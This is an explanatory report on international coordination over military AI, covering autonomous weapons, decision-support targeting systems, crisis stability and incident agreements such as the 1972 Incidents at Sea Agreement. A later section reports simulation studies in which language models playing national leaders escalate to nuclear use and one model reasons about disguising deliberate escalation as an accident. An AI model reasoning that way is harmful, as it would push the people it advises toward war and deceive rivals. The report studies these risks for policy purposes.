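# International coordination on military AI: alliances, crisis stability and testing standards for autonomous weapons

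## What is military AI, and what would governments coordinate?

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence in military systems and operations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, uses the term to cover autonomous weapons, tools that help officers make decisions, cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis. Governments have discussed rules for one of these, autonomous weapons, since 2014. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on especially harmful weapons, held their first expert meeting on the subject that year.

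Most diplomacy on military AI concerns three uses: autonomous weapons, decision-support systems, and AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. They raise different worries, mainly because people have a different role in each.

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the CCW's expert group on these weapons, uses the same three verbs, though delegates have disputed whether to include "identify".

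For example, a pilot might fly a small explosive drone by radio while watching its camera feed. Identifying a target means recognizing a shape on the road as a military truck. Selecting means choosing that truck rather than the one behind it. Engaging means applying force, in this case by diving into the truck and exploding. If a jammer cuts the radio link after the pilot marks the truck on the screen, software on the drone can keep tracking the truck and steer into it. The drone is still not acting as an autonomous weapon, because a person identified and selected the target. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) likewise excludes weapons that merely "lock on" to a target defined beforehand.

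Suppose instead that the jamming starts before the pilot has seen anything. The drone flies on to the road, its software compares the camera picture with a stored pattern for military trucks, and the drone dives at the first match without anyone having chosen that truck. The airframe, camera and chip could be identical in both cases, which is why the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* warns that a software update or a change in doctrine may be enough to make a weapon autonomous.

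Ukrainian units appear to fly both kinds. A pilot told Reuters in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) about a 20-kilometre strike on what looked like a Russian tank, which his unit could not have hit without the extra guidance. His account matches the kind of drone that finishes a human's attack. The longer-range Hornet drone seems to go further. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* quotes an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War, who describes the Hornet as able to recognise a truck or armoured vehicle and select its own target with no connection to the pilot.

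Autonomous weapons don't strictly require AI. The ICRC counts landmines as crude autonomous weapons, along with the ship-mounted guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. It says that most autonomous weapons in service attack things like missiles and radars in places without civilians, and that a person watching in real time can nearly always call them off. The ICRC worries that armed forces are loosening those constraints.

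In the best-documented recent case, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported for The New York Times that human operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station. Near the station, its software picked the exact target, most likely propane tanks, but the drone hit a wall first. Investigators found that the drones used in the city had no antennas and carried a cheap Nvidia computer.

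The claim that the machine selected its target rests mainly on the code, which Ukrainian officials say they read and which they say listed the kinds of objects to attack. Their account is specific and plausible, but they belong to one side in the war, and outsiders have not confirmed the code. The hardware is better documented, since reporters photographed the computers in two other recovered drones and Nvidia confirmed the model. However, Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by a Russian outlet in exile, points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three does not appear in the article. The missing antenna shows only that no pilot was steering by radio, and a drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need an antenna either.

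The evidence for an earlier Ukrainian case is weaker. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a drone developer's claim that ten Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers around mid-2024. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the claim.

### Decision-support systems

A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets or actions, and no weapon fires until a person decides to act on its output. It may draw on satellite images, radar, intercepted messages and phone signals to produce a list, a map or a recommendation.

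The leading example is the Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of a 2017 project to sort drone footage. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Maven now combines many data streams into one picture of the battlefield, suggests which unit and munition should strike a target, and draws up new target lists once damage reports come in. From late 2024 it incorporated Claude, a language model from Anthropic. After Anthropic refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the Pentagon barred the company and recruited other AI companies to replace it.

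Defense One (2026) lists the steps in the older routine for planning military operations. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and of places that forces must not hit, such as schools. A specialist then matches targets to munitions, a lawyer advises on the consequences, planners turn the result into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders. Maven shortens at least some of this work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that a US Army corps used it to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. By September 2026, more than 100,000 US personnel were using the system (Harper, 2026).

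The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 showed AI's effect on the tempo of strikes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, or about one every minute and a half. The White House put the US total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a statement quoted in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026).

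At that pace, the person making the final decision may not provide much of a check. People under pressure tend to accept a machine's output even when other information should make them doubt it, which psychologists call automation bias. The ICRC fears that an officer may end up as a "human rubber stamp". Critics point to the school in the Iranian town of Minab that a US cruise missile struck on the first day, killing more than 170 people, most of them children. But Klare calls AI's part in that strike unclear. He reports that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, US maps failed to show that a former military building had become a school, and the site went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times that the likely cause was human error, not new technology. Human error and AI could both have contributed, since software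 that works from an outdated map will propose outdated targets, and a hurried reviewer is less likely to notice.

Targeting is only one use of military AI. CSET describes how similar tools could plan ammunition resupply or daily air sorties. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) cites a US general who credited AI with cutting the time to get intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

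### Nuclear command and control

Nuclear command and control is the set of sensors, communication links, procedures and people through which leaders learn of an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and pass on the order. AI could help interpret warning data, advise a leader or, at the extreme, make the decision itself. In 2024 the United States and China reached an understanding that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons (Wang, 2026, *Could military AI use be on the agenda*). That leaves open how far AI may shape the information those humans see, and a wrong warning could matter a great deal even if a president still gives the order.

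### The law that already applies

No government has to start from nothing. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, covers every weapon and method of war, including those that use AI. ICRC's *Main IHL rules governing hostilities* (2017) sets out three basic duties for anyone who attacks:

- **Distinction:** attackers must always tell civilians and civilian objects apart from military targets, and may aim only at military targets.
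- **Proportionality:** they must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precaution:** they must take all feasible steps to spare civilians, and must call off a strike if new information suggests that it would be unlawful.

These duties appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC holds that they are also customary law, which binds states through general practice whether or not they joined the treaty. The protocol also requires its parties to review whether new weapons are lawful.

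The legal duties fall on people, such as the commander who launches a drone, and not on the drone itself. Before launching an autonomous weapon, the commander has to judge every strike it might make, anywhere it might fly, for as long as it stays active. This is manageable for a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea. It is much harder for a weapon that might strike a gas station, which is normally civilian but can become a lawful target if an army fuels its vehicles there. Software can learn from pictures to find a propane tank, but the pictures do not show whose vehicles refuel beside it.

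### What coordination is for

Governments that coordinate on military AI have one or more of three aims. The first is to let allies fight together. If one country lets software select targets and its partner forbids this, their officers cannot easily share a target list or a mission. An article in Small Wars Journal predicts friction and legal uncertainty in joint operations unless the United States and its allies agree on definitions and limits. The need is growing. US Central Command has announced a military AI task force with the United Arab Emirates, its first such task force with a single partner country.

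Rivals want to avoid a war that neither intended. The ICRC warns that faster operations raise the risk of miscalculation and escalation, since they leave less time to find out whether a strange event was an attack or a fault. Rivals need less from each other than allies do. They can keep their software secret as long as they can explain an accident quickly and be believed.

The remaining aim is to ensure that weapons work as intended. An unreliable weapon endangers its own side as well as civilians, so every armed force has some reason to test. Wartime conditions are difficult to test for because enemies adapt and deceive, and data collected before the fighting can soon stop matching conditions on the battlefield. Shared testing standards would let one government rely on another's results without repeating all the tests.

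These aims can conflict. Allies who connect their targeting systems will probably act faster together, which gives a rival less time to think.

### Kinds of agreement

Governments can write their commitments down in several forms, which differ mostly in whom they bind.

| Form | What it is | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | A written agreement under international law | States that join it, and no others |
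| Political declaration | A public statement of what governments intend to do | Nobody in law; a government that breaks its word risks its reputation |
| Confidence-building measure | A step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting arms, such as a hotline | The governments that agree to it, in law only if they put it in a treaty |
| Alliance policy | Common rules that allies set for themselves | Members, through their own orders and pressure from allies |
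| Technical standard | A specification for building or testing equipment | Manufacturers and armed forces, once a government writes it into a contract or regulation |

Even a treaty may not bind every member of an alliance. Türkiye, a NATO member, never joined Additional Protocol I. According to a United Nations transcript, when the CCW's expert group was finishing its text on 4 September 2026, the Turkish delegate stated for the record that the passages on legal reviews apply to each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations. Allies that accept the same text can therefore have different obligations under it.

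### From proposal to practice

This report uses four grades of progress to distinguish signed statements from working systems. News reports often treat the two as the same kind of progress. A hotline is a useful example of how the grades differ.

If a researcher suggests a telephone line on which two rival governments could report accidents involving AI, the line is *proposed*. It is *endorsed* if the governments sign a non-binding statement supporting it, and *adopted* when they write it into binding policy, an agreement or law. It is *in operation* only when it has staff and money and officials use it, so a line that nobody answers in a crisis is at most adopted. A line can stay at any of these grades for years.

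The United States has at least adopted Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...", but it applies only to the American military. The 2024 understanding between the United States and China on nuclear weapons counts as endorsed.

The UN text is easier to misread because diplomats use the word "adopt" more loosely. The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair later told delegates in a United Nations (2026) transcript. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) puts the number of countries at 128. But the report contains elements of a possible agreement "without prejudging its nature". The text therefore counts as endorsed, because governments had not decided whether those elements would become law. The group left the next step to a CCW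 review conference in November.

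## How could military AI make a crisis more dangerous, or less?

Two governments can end up in a war that neither wanted if each believes the other is about to attack. Crisis stability prevents this. It exists when neither side gains by striking first and neither believes it must. Whether military AI weakens or strengthens crisis stability depends largely on how much a surprise attack would achieve and how well each side can tell an attack from an accident.

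### Schelling's burglar

The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether fear alone could lead two rational enemies into war. In the version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both men would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects *him* to shoot, and each extra layer of suspicion seems to add a reason to fire first.

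The strength of that reason depends on how much each side would lose in each outcome. The table gives made-up losses for one side in a crisis, and the other side faces the same ones.

| | The other side waits | The other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **You wait** | 0 | 10 |
| **You strike** | 4 | 7 |

If the other side will certainly wait, you should wait too. If it will certainly strike, you lose less by striking. Between those extremes, the choice depends on *p*, the probability that the other side strikes:

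- Waiting costs 10 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is 10*p*.
- Striking costs 7 with probability *p* and 4 with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 3*p*.
- Striking is cheaper when 4 + 3*p* < 10*p*, which means when *p* is above 4/7, or about 0.57.

Suppose that both sides now field faster AI systems. A surprise attack destroys more of the enemy's forces before they can respond, so the loss from striking first falls to 2, and the loss from waiting and being attacked rises to 12. If *p* is the chance that the other side attacks, waiting now has an expected loss of 12*p*, and striking has one of 7*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 5*p*. Striking has the lower expected loss when 2 + 5*p* < 12*p*, so the threshold drops to 2/7, or about 0.29. A government that puts the chance of attack at 40% would have waited before, when its expected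 loss was 4.0 from waiting and 5.2 from striking. Now it would strike, with an expected loss of 4.0 against 4.8 for waiting, even though neither government has become more hostile.

In Schelling's formulation, striking is the better choice once the odds of an attack, *p*/(1 − *p*), exceed the loss from attacking by mistake divided by the loss from mistakenly failing to attack. In this example, that threshold falls from 4/3 to 2/5.

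He also found that, unlike in the burglar story, fear does not build on itself if both players calculate coolly and both know the basic risk that the other will attack for no good reason. If that risk is above the threshold for at least one of them, both attack. If it is below the threshold for both, the extra layers of suspicion make no difference. A gradual spiral needs something more, such as nervous people or an imperfect warning system.

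*Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, raises a serious historical objection to this way of thinking. It finds little evidence that accidents, surprise attacks or inadvertent escalation have been the main causes of modern wars. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor followed American demands that both governments knew made war very likely. Most historians now attribute the First World War to deliberate political choices more than to mobilisation timetables. This is a good argument against expecting AI to start a war without an existing political conflict. It has less force when politics has already brought two armed governments close to war, which is the situation Schelling's model describes.

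### Speed and false alarms

An officer with an hour to check a warning can call a second radar station or ask for a new satellite picture, but one with two minutes has to act on the first report or ignore it.

The first report of an attack may be wrong in either direction. In Schelling's example, operators can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for an attacking plane and "retaliate" against an enemy who has done nothing. For a given budget, guarding against one error makes the other more likely. A frightened government tends to act on weaker evidence, which raises the chance that it attacks by mistake. If its rival sees this and does the same, each side's fear increases the other's.

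AI might reduce both kinds of error, but even a very good detector can mislead when real attacks are rare. Imagine one that catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of nights without an attack. Before the alarm sounds, leaders think there is a 1 in 100 chance of an attack that night. True and false alarms are then equally likely, so an alarm means only a 50% chance of an attack. With the original payoffs in the game, 50% is below the threshold for striking, so the leaders should wait. With the faster systems, it is above the threshold, so they should strike.

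### Machines facing machines

Opposing automated systems can seriously escalate an incident before any person looks at it. Suppose one side's patrol drones switch on their targeting radar whenever a foreign drone comes within ten kilometres, and the other side's drones fire at anything that points a targeting radar at them. Each rule may look prudent to the officers who wrote it, but nobody has considered the two together, and when the patrols meet, the shooting starts within seconds.

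*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by Wong, Yurchak, Button and colleagues at the US institute RAND, describes a wargame, an exercise in which players make decisions in an imagined conflict. The speed of the players' autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also switched their systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve. Handing a decision to a machine may work as a threat because the government can't back down as easily, but it also makes an accident harder to stop.

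Misread signals are a related danger. The RAND researchers expect machines to be worse than people at understanding rivals' signals, especially signals of de-escalation. If a warship slows down and turns away to offer a way out of a confrontation, a human captain might recognise the offer, but software that looks only for threats would miss it. RAND calls the report exploratory, and a single game can show that this kind of escalation is possible but not how often it would happen.

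### Trusting the machine too much, or too little

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for automation bias with a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, some of it wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The results resembled the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident and people who know more judge better.

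For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, against 9.0% for the comparison group. For trials in which the AI was wrong, they estimate the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for age, sex, views of AI and skill in the practice rounds.

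The cadets did no better at accepting good advice. They failed to follow correct advice from the AI in 44.4% of trials, and the public in 45.1%, although some participants may have been confident in their own answers. Rejecting a machine's correct output can also be deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it and shot the plane down.

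Training may explain why the cadets resisted bad advice better, but the experiment can't prove it because the two groups took the test about three years apart and the cadets started out knowing more about AI. Sorting pictures for a few bonus points is also very different from standing a night watch in a real crisis. The researchers cite a more worrying result from an older review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors with systems that were always highly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. If the same is true in armed forces, better AI would make fewer mistakes, but its users would catch a smaller share of them.

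### Acts that nobody ordered

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without authorisation from Moscow. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) recounts that President Kennedy said the United States should bomb the anti-aircraft missile sites if anyone fired on more planes. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) lists the difficulty of controlling others as one of three sources of risk when governments push a nuclear crisis to the brink of war, along with accidents and leaders' self-control.

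Autonomous weapons add another possible explanation for a strange attack. A leader may have ordered it, a local officer may have acted alone, or the software may have picked the wrong target, and all three can look identical to the victim. If the victim wrongly assumes that a leader ordered the attack, it may retaliate for an accident. Leaders can also blame the software for an attack they did order. This limits how much a hotline can help, since the victim may be unable to tell an honest explanation from a false one.

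### Language models in simulated crises

Some researchers have had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders in simulations. The results matter even if no government ever lets a model make a leader's decisions, because armed forces already use such models to support planning, and a model that tends to recommend escalation could influence the people who use it.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), an early study, found that several models of the time tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in the same two-move game, about a clash between an American carrier group and a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels. People and models agreed on about half of the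 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. How aggressive the models were also depended on their instructions, such as whether to write out a discussion among the players or just state the team's actions.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) set three models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, against each other as leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match, without seeing the other side's choice. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

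At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats, alerts and strikes.

Deadlines seemed to change the models' behaviour a great deal. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight games with a deadline. Its median peak on the game's escalation scale, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, rose from 175 to 900. However, Payne did not run the same scenario with and without a deadline, so other features of the scenarios may explain part of the change.

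The games also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme one, and only that model learned that the change was an accident. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action and an accident escalated it to all-out war. Some models tried to exploit the confusion. Claude reasoned that its opponent might mistake an accidental escalation for part of a plan, which would give cover for a deliberate one.

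The rules of the game probably encouraged escalation, because on each turn territory shifted toward whichever side had taken the more escalatory action, and a large enough lead won the game.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) gives some reason to think that such design choices matter. The researchers, from the US national laboratory Lawrence Livermore, simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers without telling the AI players what to aim for. The players avoided war, and did so again after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

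Other analysts blame the models' training data, which they say contains far more writing about threats and deterrence than about backing down. The evidence doesn't yet settle the matter, because League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves while Payne's chose from a menu. League and Dawson have proposed an experiment with a few hundred runs that would vary the goals and the menu separately.

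Even a very large experiment of this kind would mainly measure how the models behave. League and Dawson point out that running a biased model a thousand times just repeats the bias, and there is no record of nuclear wars between great powers to check the results against. The models may also not be reasoning about the situation they are given. In Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

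Games with human players have other weaknesses, because the players know that nobody will die and tend to be biased toward action. Lin-Greenberg says a wargame can show that a response is plausible but can't predict how a real crisis would go. For a government, Payne's results are mainly useful as a warning about the software, since a model that looks restrained in one test may behave very differently in another.

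### How AI and drones could calm a crisis

Uncrewed aircraft may make some incidents easier to contain, because shooting one down kills nobody. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Lin-Greenberg tested this idea by randomly assigning 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that they had lost a Predator drone, and the other three learned that they had lost a crewed plane and the four people on board. All three teams that lost a crewed plane recommended military strikes, but none of the drone teams did. The drone teams preferred steps such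 as a diplomatic protest, fighter escorts for later flights or a route farther from the border.

Seven teams is a tiny sample, but luck doesn't explain such a clean split well. If three teams would have called for strikes whatever they had lost, the chance that exactly those three would get the crewed plane is 1 in 35. A survey experiment with military officers also supported the finding. But the drone in the game had a remote pilot and carried no weapons, so the result gives little evidence of how a government would respond to an autonomous weapon that killed its people.

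Drones may also cause more incidents, since leaders will send them where they would hesitate to send a pilot. MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes Lin-Greenberg's view that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", which gives governments more ways to clash without going to war. If an air force switched to drones and lost ten times as many aircraft, the overall risk of war would fall only if each loss were less than a tenth as likely to start one. Lin-Greenberg also expects that repeated losses could lead to a harsher response.

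The other main argument for AI is that it could give better warning. If drones and software can spot an army as it assembles, its target has time to prepare and the attacker loses the benefit of surprise. Some analysts call this "deterrence by detection". In the game above, early warning would reduce the loss from waiting. If that loss fell from 10 to 8 and nothing else changed, striking would be the better choice only when 4 + 3*p* < 8*p*, so the threshold for *p* would rise from 0.57 to 0.8.

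Schelling concluded from this logic that a government can gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business.

But AI can also find things that a rival needs to hide. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported that experts brought together by RAND worried that faster analysis of more sensor data could convince countries that their nuclear forces were vulnerable. A government that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike has a reason to launch them early. Tracking the mobile missiles that a rival relies on for retaliation can therefore make a crisis worse, even though spotting tanks near a border can calm one, and the same satellites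 and software may be able to do both.

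## Which measures could stop an accident from becoming a war?

In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea, after years of collisions and near misses. Their Incidents at Sea Agreement set out how crews should behave near each other and gave officers a way to talk afterwards, but it didn't limit either side's arms. Some researchers now want a similar agreement for autonomous weapons.

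The main list of options is *AI and International Stability* (2021), which Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They offered their confidence-building measures as ideas to examine and described the drawbacks of each. The same year, the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up, urged the US government to discuss AI and crisis stability with Russia and China.

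### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making close passes by the aircraft carrier USS Essex, and the bomber's whole crew died. The year before, Soviet warships had collided with an American destroyer in the Sea of Japan. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, describes nearly a decade of such encounters, in which ships bumped each other on purpose and crews staged mock attacks. The United States proposed talks in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and the two sides signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

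Under the agreement, ships must stay far enough apart to avoid a collision, and a ship watching another must not endanger it. Crews may not aim guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships or shine searchlights at their bridges, and pilots may not perform aerobatics over those ships. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft. In 1974 the navies adopted their own code of signals so a captain could tell the other crew what he was about to do.

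The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction the navy has since replaced, told American commanders what to do after an incident. The ship had to report it promptly by message. Naval staff in Washington could then raise it with the Russian naval attaché, the officer who represents his navy at the embassy. Under the instruction, this did not count as a diplomatic protest. Within 15 working days the ship had to send a full report with a chronology, a chart and preferably video. The two navies discussed these reports at their annual review. Commanders had to report alleged American violations as well as Russian ones.

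### Did it work?

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. He opposes a similar agreement with China, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the success of this one. In 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Yom Kippur War, and no serious incident occurred between them.

However, US-Soviet relations were improving in the early 1970s, and incidents might have fallen anyway. Evidence from worse years is more useful. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts how the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations around the USS Harlan County in eight days of April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review. A Pentagon lawyer replied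 that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, and two weeks later the Americans were in Moscow for it. They skipped the lavish social events, and their hosts repeatedly said that the Soviet navy hadn't invaded Afghanistan.

Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when a pattern of Soviet harassment appeared, the Americans raised it at the next annual meeting "and those practices stopped." He said the US Navy also changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. Lehman spoke for only one of the two navies, but he described specific changes on both sides, which are harder to attribute to a general improvement in relations.

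The agreement has worked less well since Russia seized Crimea in 2014. An article for the U.S. Naval Institute describes Russian attack aircraft making repeated low passes over the destroyer USS Donald Cook in 2016, and a fighter coming within 50 feet of an American patrol plane in 2017. The annual reviews also lapsed for a time after November 2013, according to Stars and Stripes' *Russian, American naval officials discuss safety at sea*. The counts of incidents are doubtful too, because the U.S. Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022) warned commanders that they were underreporting encounters with Russian forces.

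The rules seem to have helped when both governments wanted their crews to stop taking risks, but they can do much less when a government orders a dangerous pass to send a message.

The agreement has operated for most of its life. The U.S. and Russian navies reviewed it in Moscow in 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021), but it is unclear whether they have met since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists eleven other NATO members that signed their own versions. New agreements are hard to get. The Russian state outlet RT reported in *Дания отказалась от соглашения с Россией о предотвращении ЧП в море* (2026) that Denmark turned down a Russian proposal for one in October 2026.

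### Rules of behaviour for machines

Of Horowitz and Scharre's proposals, the "international autonomous incidents agreement" most closely follows the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Governments would write down how their uncrewed ships and aircraft behave near other forces. They would also share information about deployments in disputed areas and set up a channel for questions, possibly with a hotline for incidents in progress. The agreement would address two of the dangers described earlier: automated systems that trigger each other, and attacks that nobody can interpret.

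Rivals can see whether a drone boat keeps its distance, but they can't inspect its software from the outside. CNAS regards this as a major advantage of rules about behaviour over limits on the technology.

The 1972 agreement requires ships to stay "well clear" but leaves the distance to captains' judgement. The Soviet side wanted fixed distances, but the US Navy refused. A captain can work out what "well clear" means in fog or a crowded strait, while a programmer has to turn it into something software can test. If two navies choose different numbers, their boats will be programmed with different safe distances. Negotiators would probably have to reopen the argument over fixed distances. The U.S. Naval Institute article suggests that these make more sense now that ships can measure them easily with radar and GPS.

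Rules also fail when obeying them puts a military's own forces at too much risk. Before the First World War, the law on capturing merchant ships was written for attackers on the surface. A submarine that surfaced to follow the rules risked being sunk, so navies abandoned them and sank ships without warning. Countries could similarly abandon an autonomous incidents agreement if its rules made their drones easy to destroy.

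Another weakness is that an agreement between navies covers only naval and air forces. In 2009, two Chinese cargo ships directed by government vessels tried to snag the cable that the American surveillance ship USNS Impeccable was towing, then stopped in front of the American ship and forced it to make an emergency stop. Pedrozo points out that the 1972 rules would not have applied to such cargo ships. A government could get around the new rules by giving its drone boats to the coast guard or a private company.

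China and the United States have had maritime safety agreements since 1998 and 2014, but incidents have continued. An article for the U.S. Naval Institute notes that the 1998 agreement borrowed much of the 1972 text but left out its signalling system. The agreements are in operation, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026) reported that the two militaries met in Shanghai in November and reviewed the rules for encounters at sea and in the air. Its brief account does not mention autonomous craft. In 2020, a senior colonel in the Chinese army argued for confidence-building measures on military AI and cited the 1972 agreement as an example. An agreement on autonomous incidents still appears to be only a proposal.

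A government could also act alone by announcing that its autonomous ships will never fire first but will fire back if attacked. If every navy did this and meant it, no autonomous ship would start a fight, provided its software correctly recognised attacks. A ship that mistook a collision or a faulty sensor reading for gunfire would fire on someone who had done nothing.

### Marking, notice, limits and recall

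**Marking.** Armed forces could use paint, lights or radio broadcasts to show that a craft is acting autonomously, though this is only a proposal so far. If the craft then did something strange, the other side would know that no pilot had chosen the manoeuvre. But anyone can paint an "autonomous" mark on a remotely piloted boat, so the mark isn't proof in the way that a fighter jet proves it has missiles by tipping its wing to show them. Many craft also switch between modes, and CNAS notes that even operators have misunderstood what their own automated systems were doing. If a rival trusted a mark and misread it, the result could be worse than having no mark.

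**Notification.** A government would tell its rivals where and when it planned to exercise or patrol with autonomous craft, so that they didn't mistake the activity for preparations for an attack. Some governments already do this for missile launches. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) found that narrow agreements between two countries to announce launches have been durable and successful. The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to notify each other before major strategic exercises (U.S. Department of Defense, *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises*).

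Notification has been proposed for autonomous systems, but it works best for rare and conspicuous events. A navy might launch hundreds of small drones in a week, and its rival would soon stop reading the notices. An attacker could also announce an exercise as cover for moving its forces into place.

**Geographic limits.** Governments could keep autonomous systems out of places where a mistake would be especially dangerous, such as a demilitarised zone or the flight path of commercial airliners. But the places most likely to produce a crisis are often ones that two governments claim, and staying out might look like giving up the claim. CNAS therefore thinks limits are most promising where both sides already accept that a territory is in dispute and have some rules for keeping their forces apart.

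Earlier agreements between India and China didn't prevent fighting on their border in 2020, but the soldiers mostly avoided using firearms, as the agreements required, and this probably kept the death toll down. In 1989, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on "Special Caution Areas", where neither would dangerously hamper the other's operations. Off-limits areas for autonomous weapons have only been proposed.

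**Recall and self-deactivation.** If leaders agree to a ceasefire, they need to be able to stop their weapons. In the War of 1812, American and British troops fought the Battle of New Orleans after their governments had made peace, because the news had not reached them. An autonomous weapon without a radio link could create the same problem.

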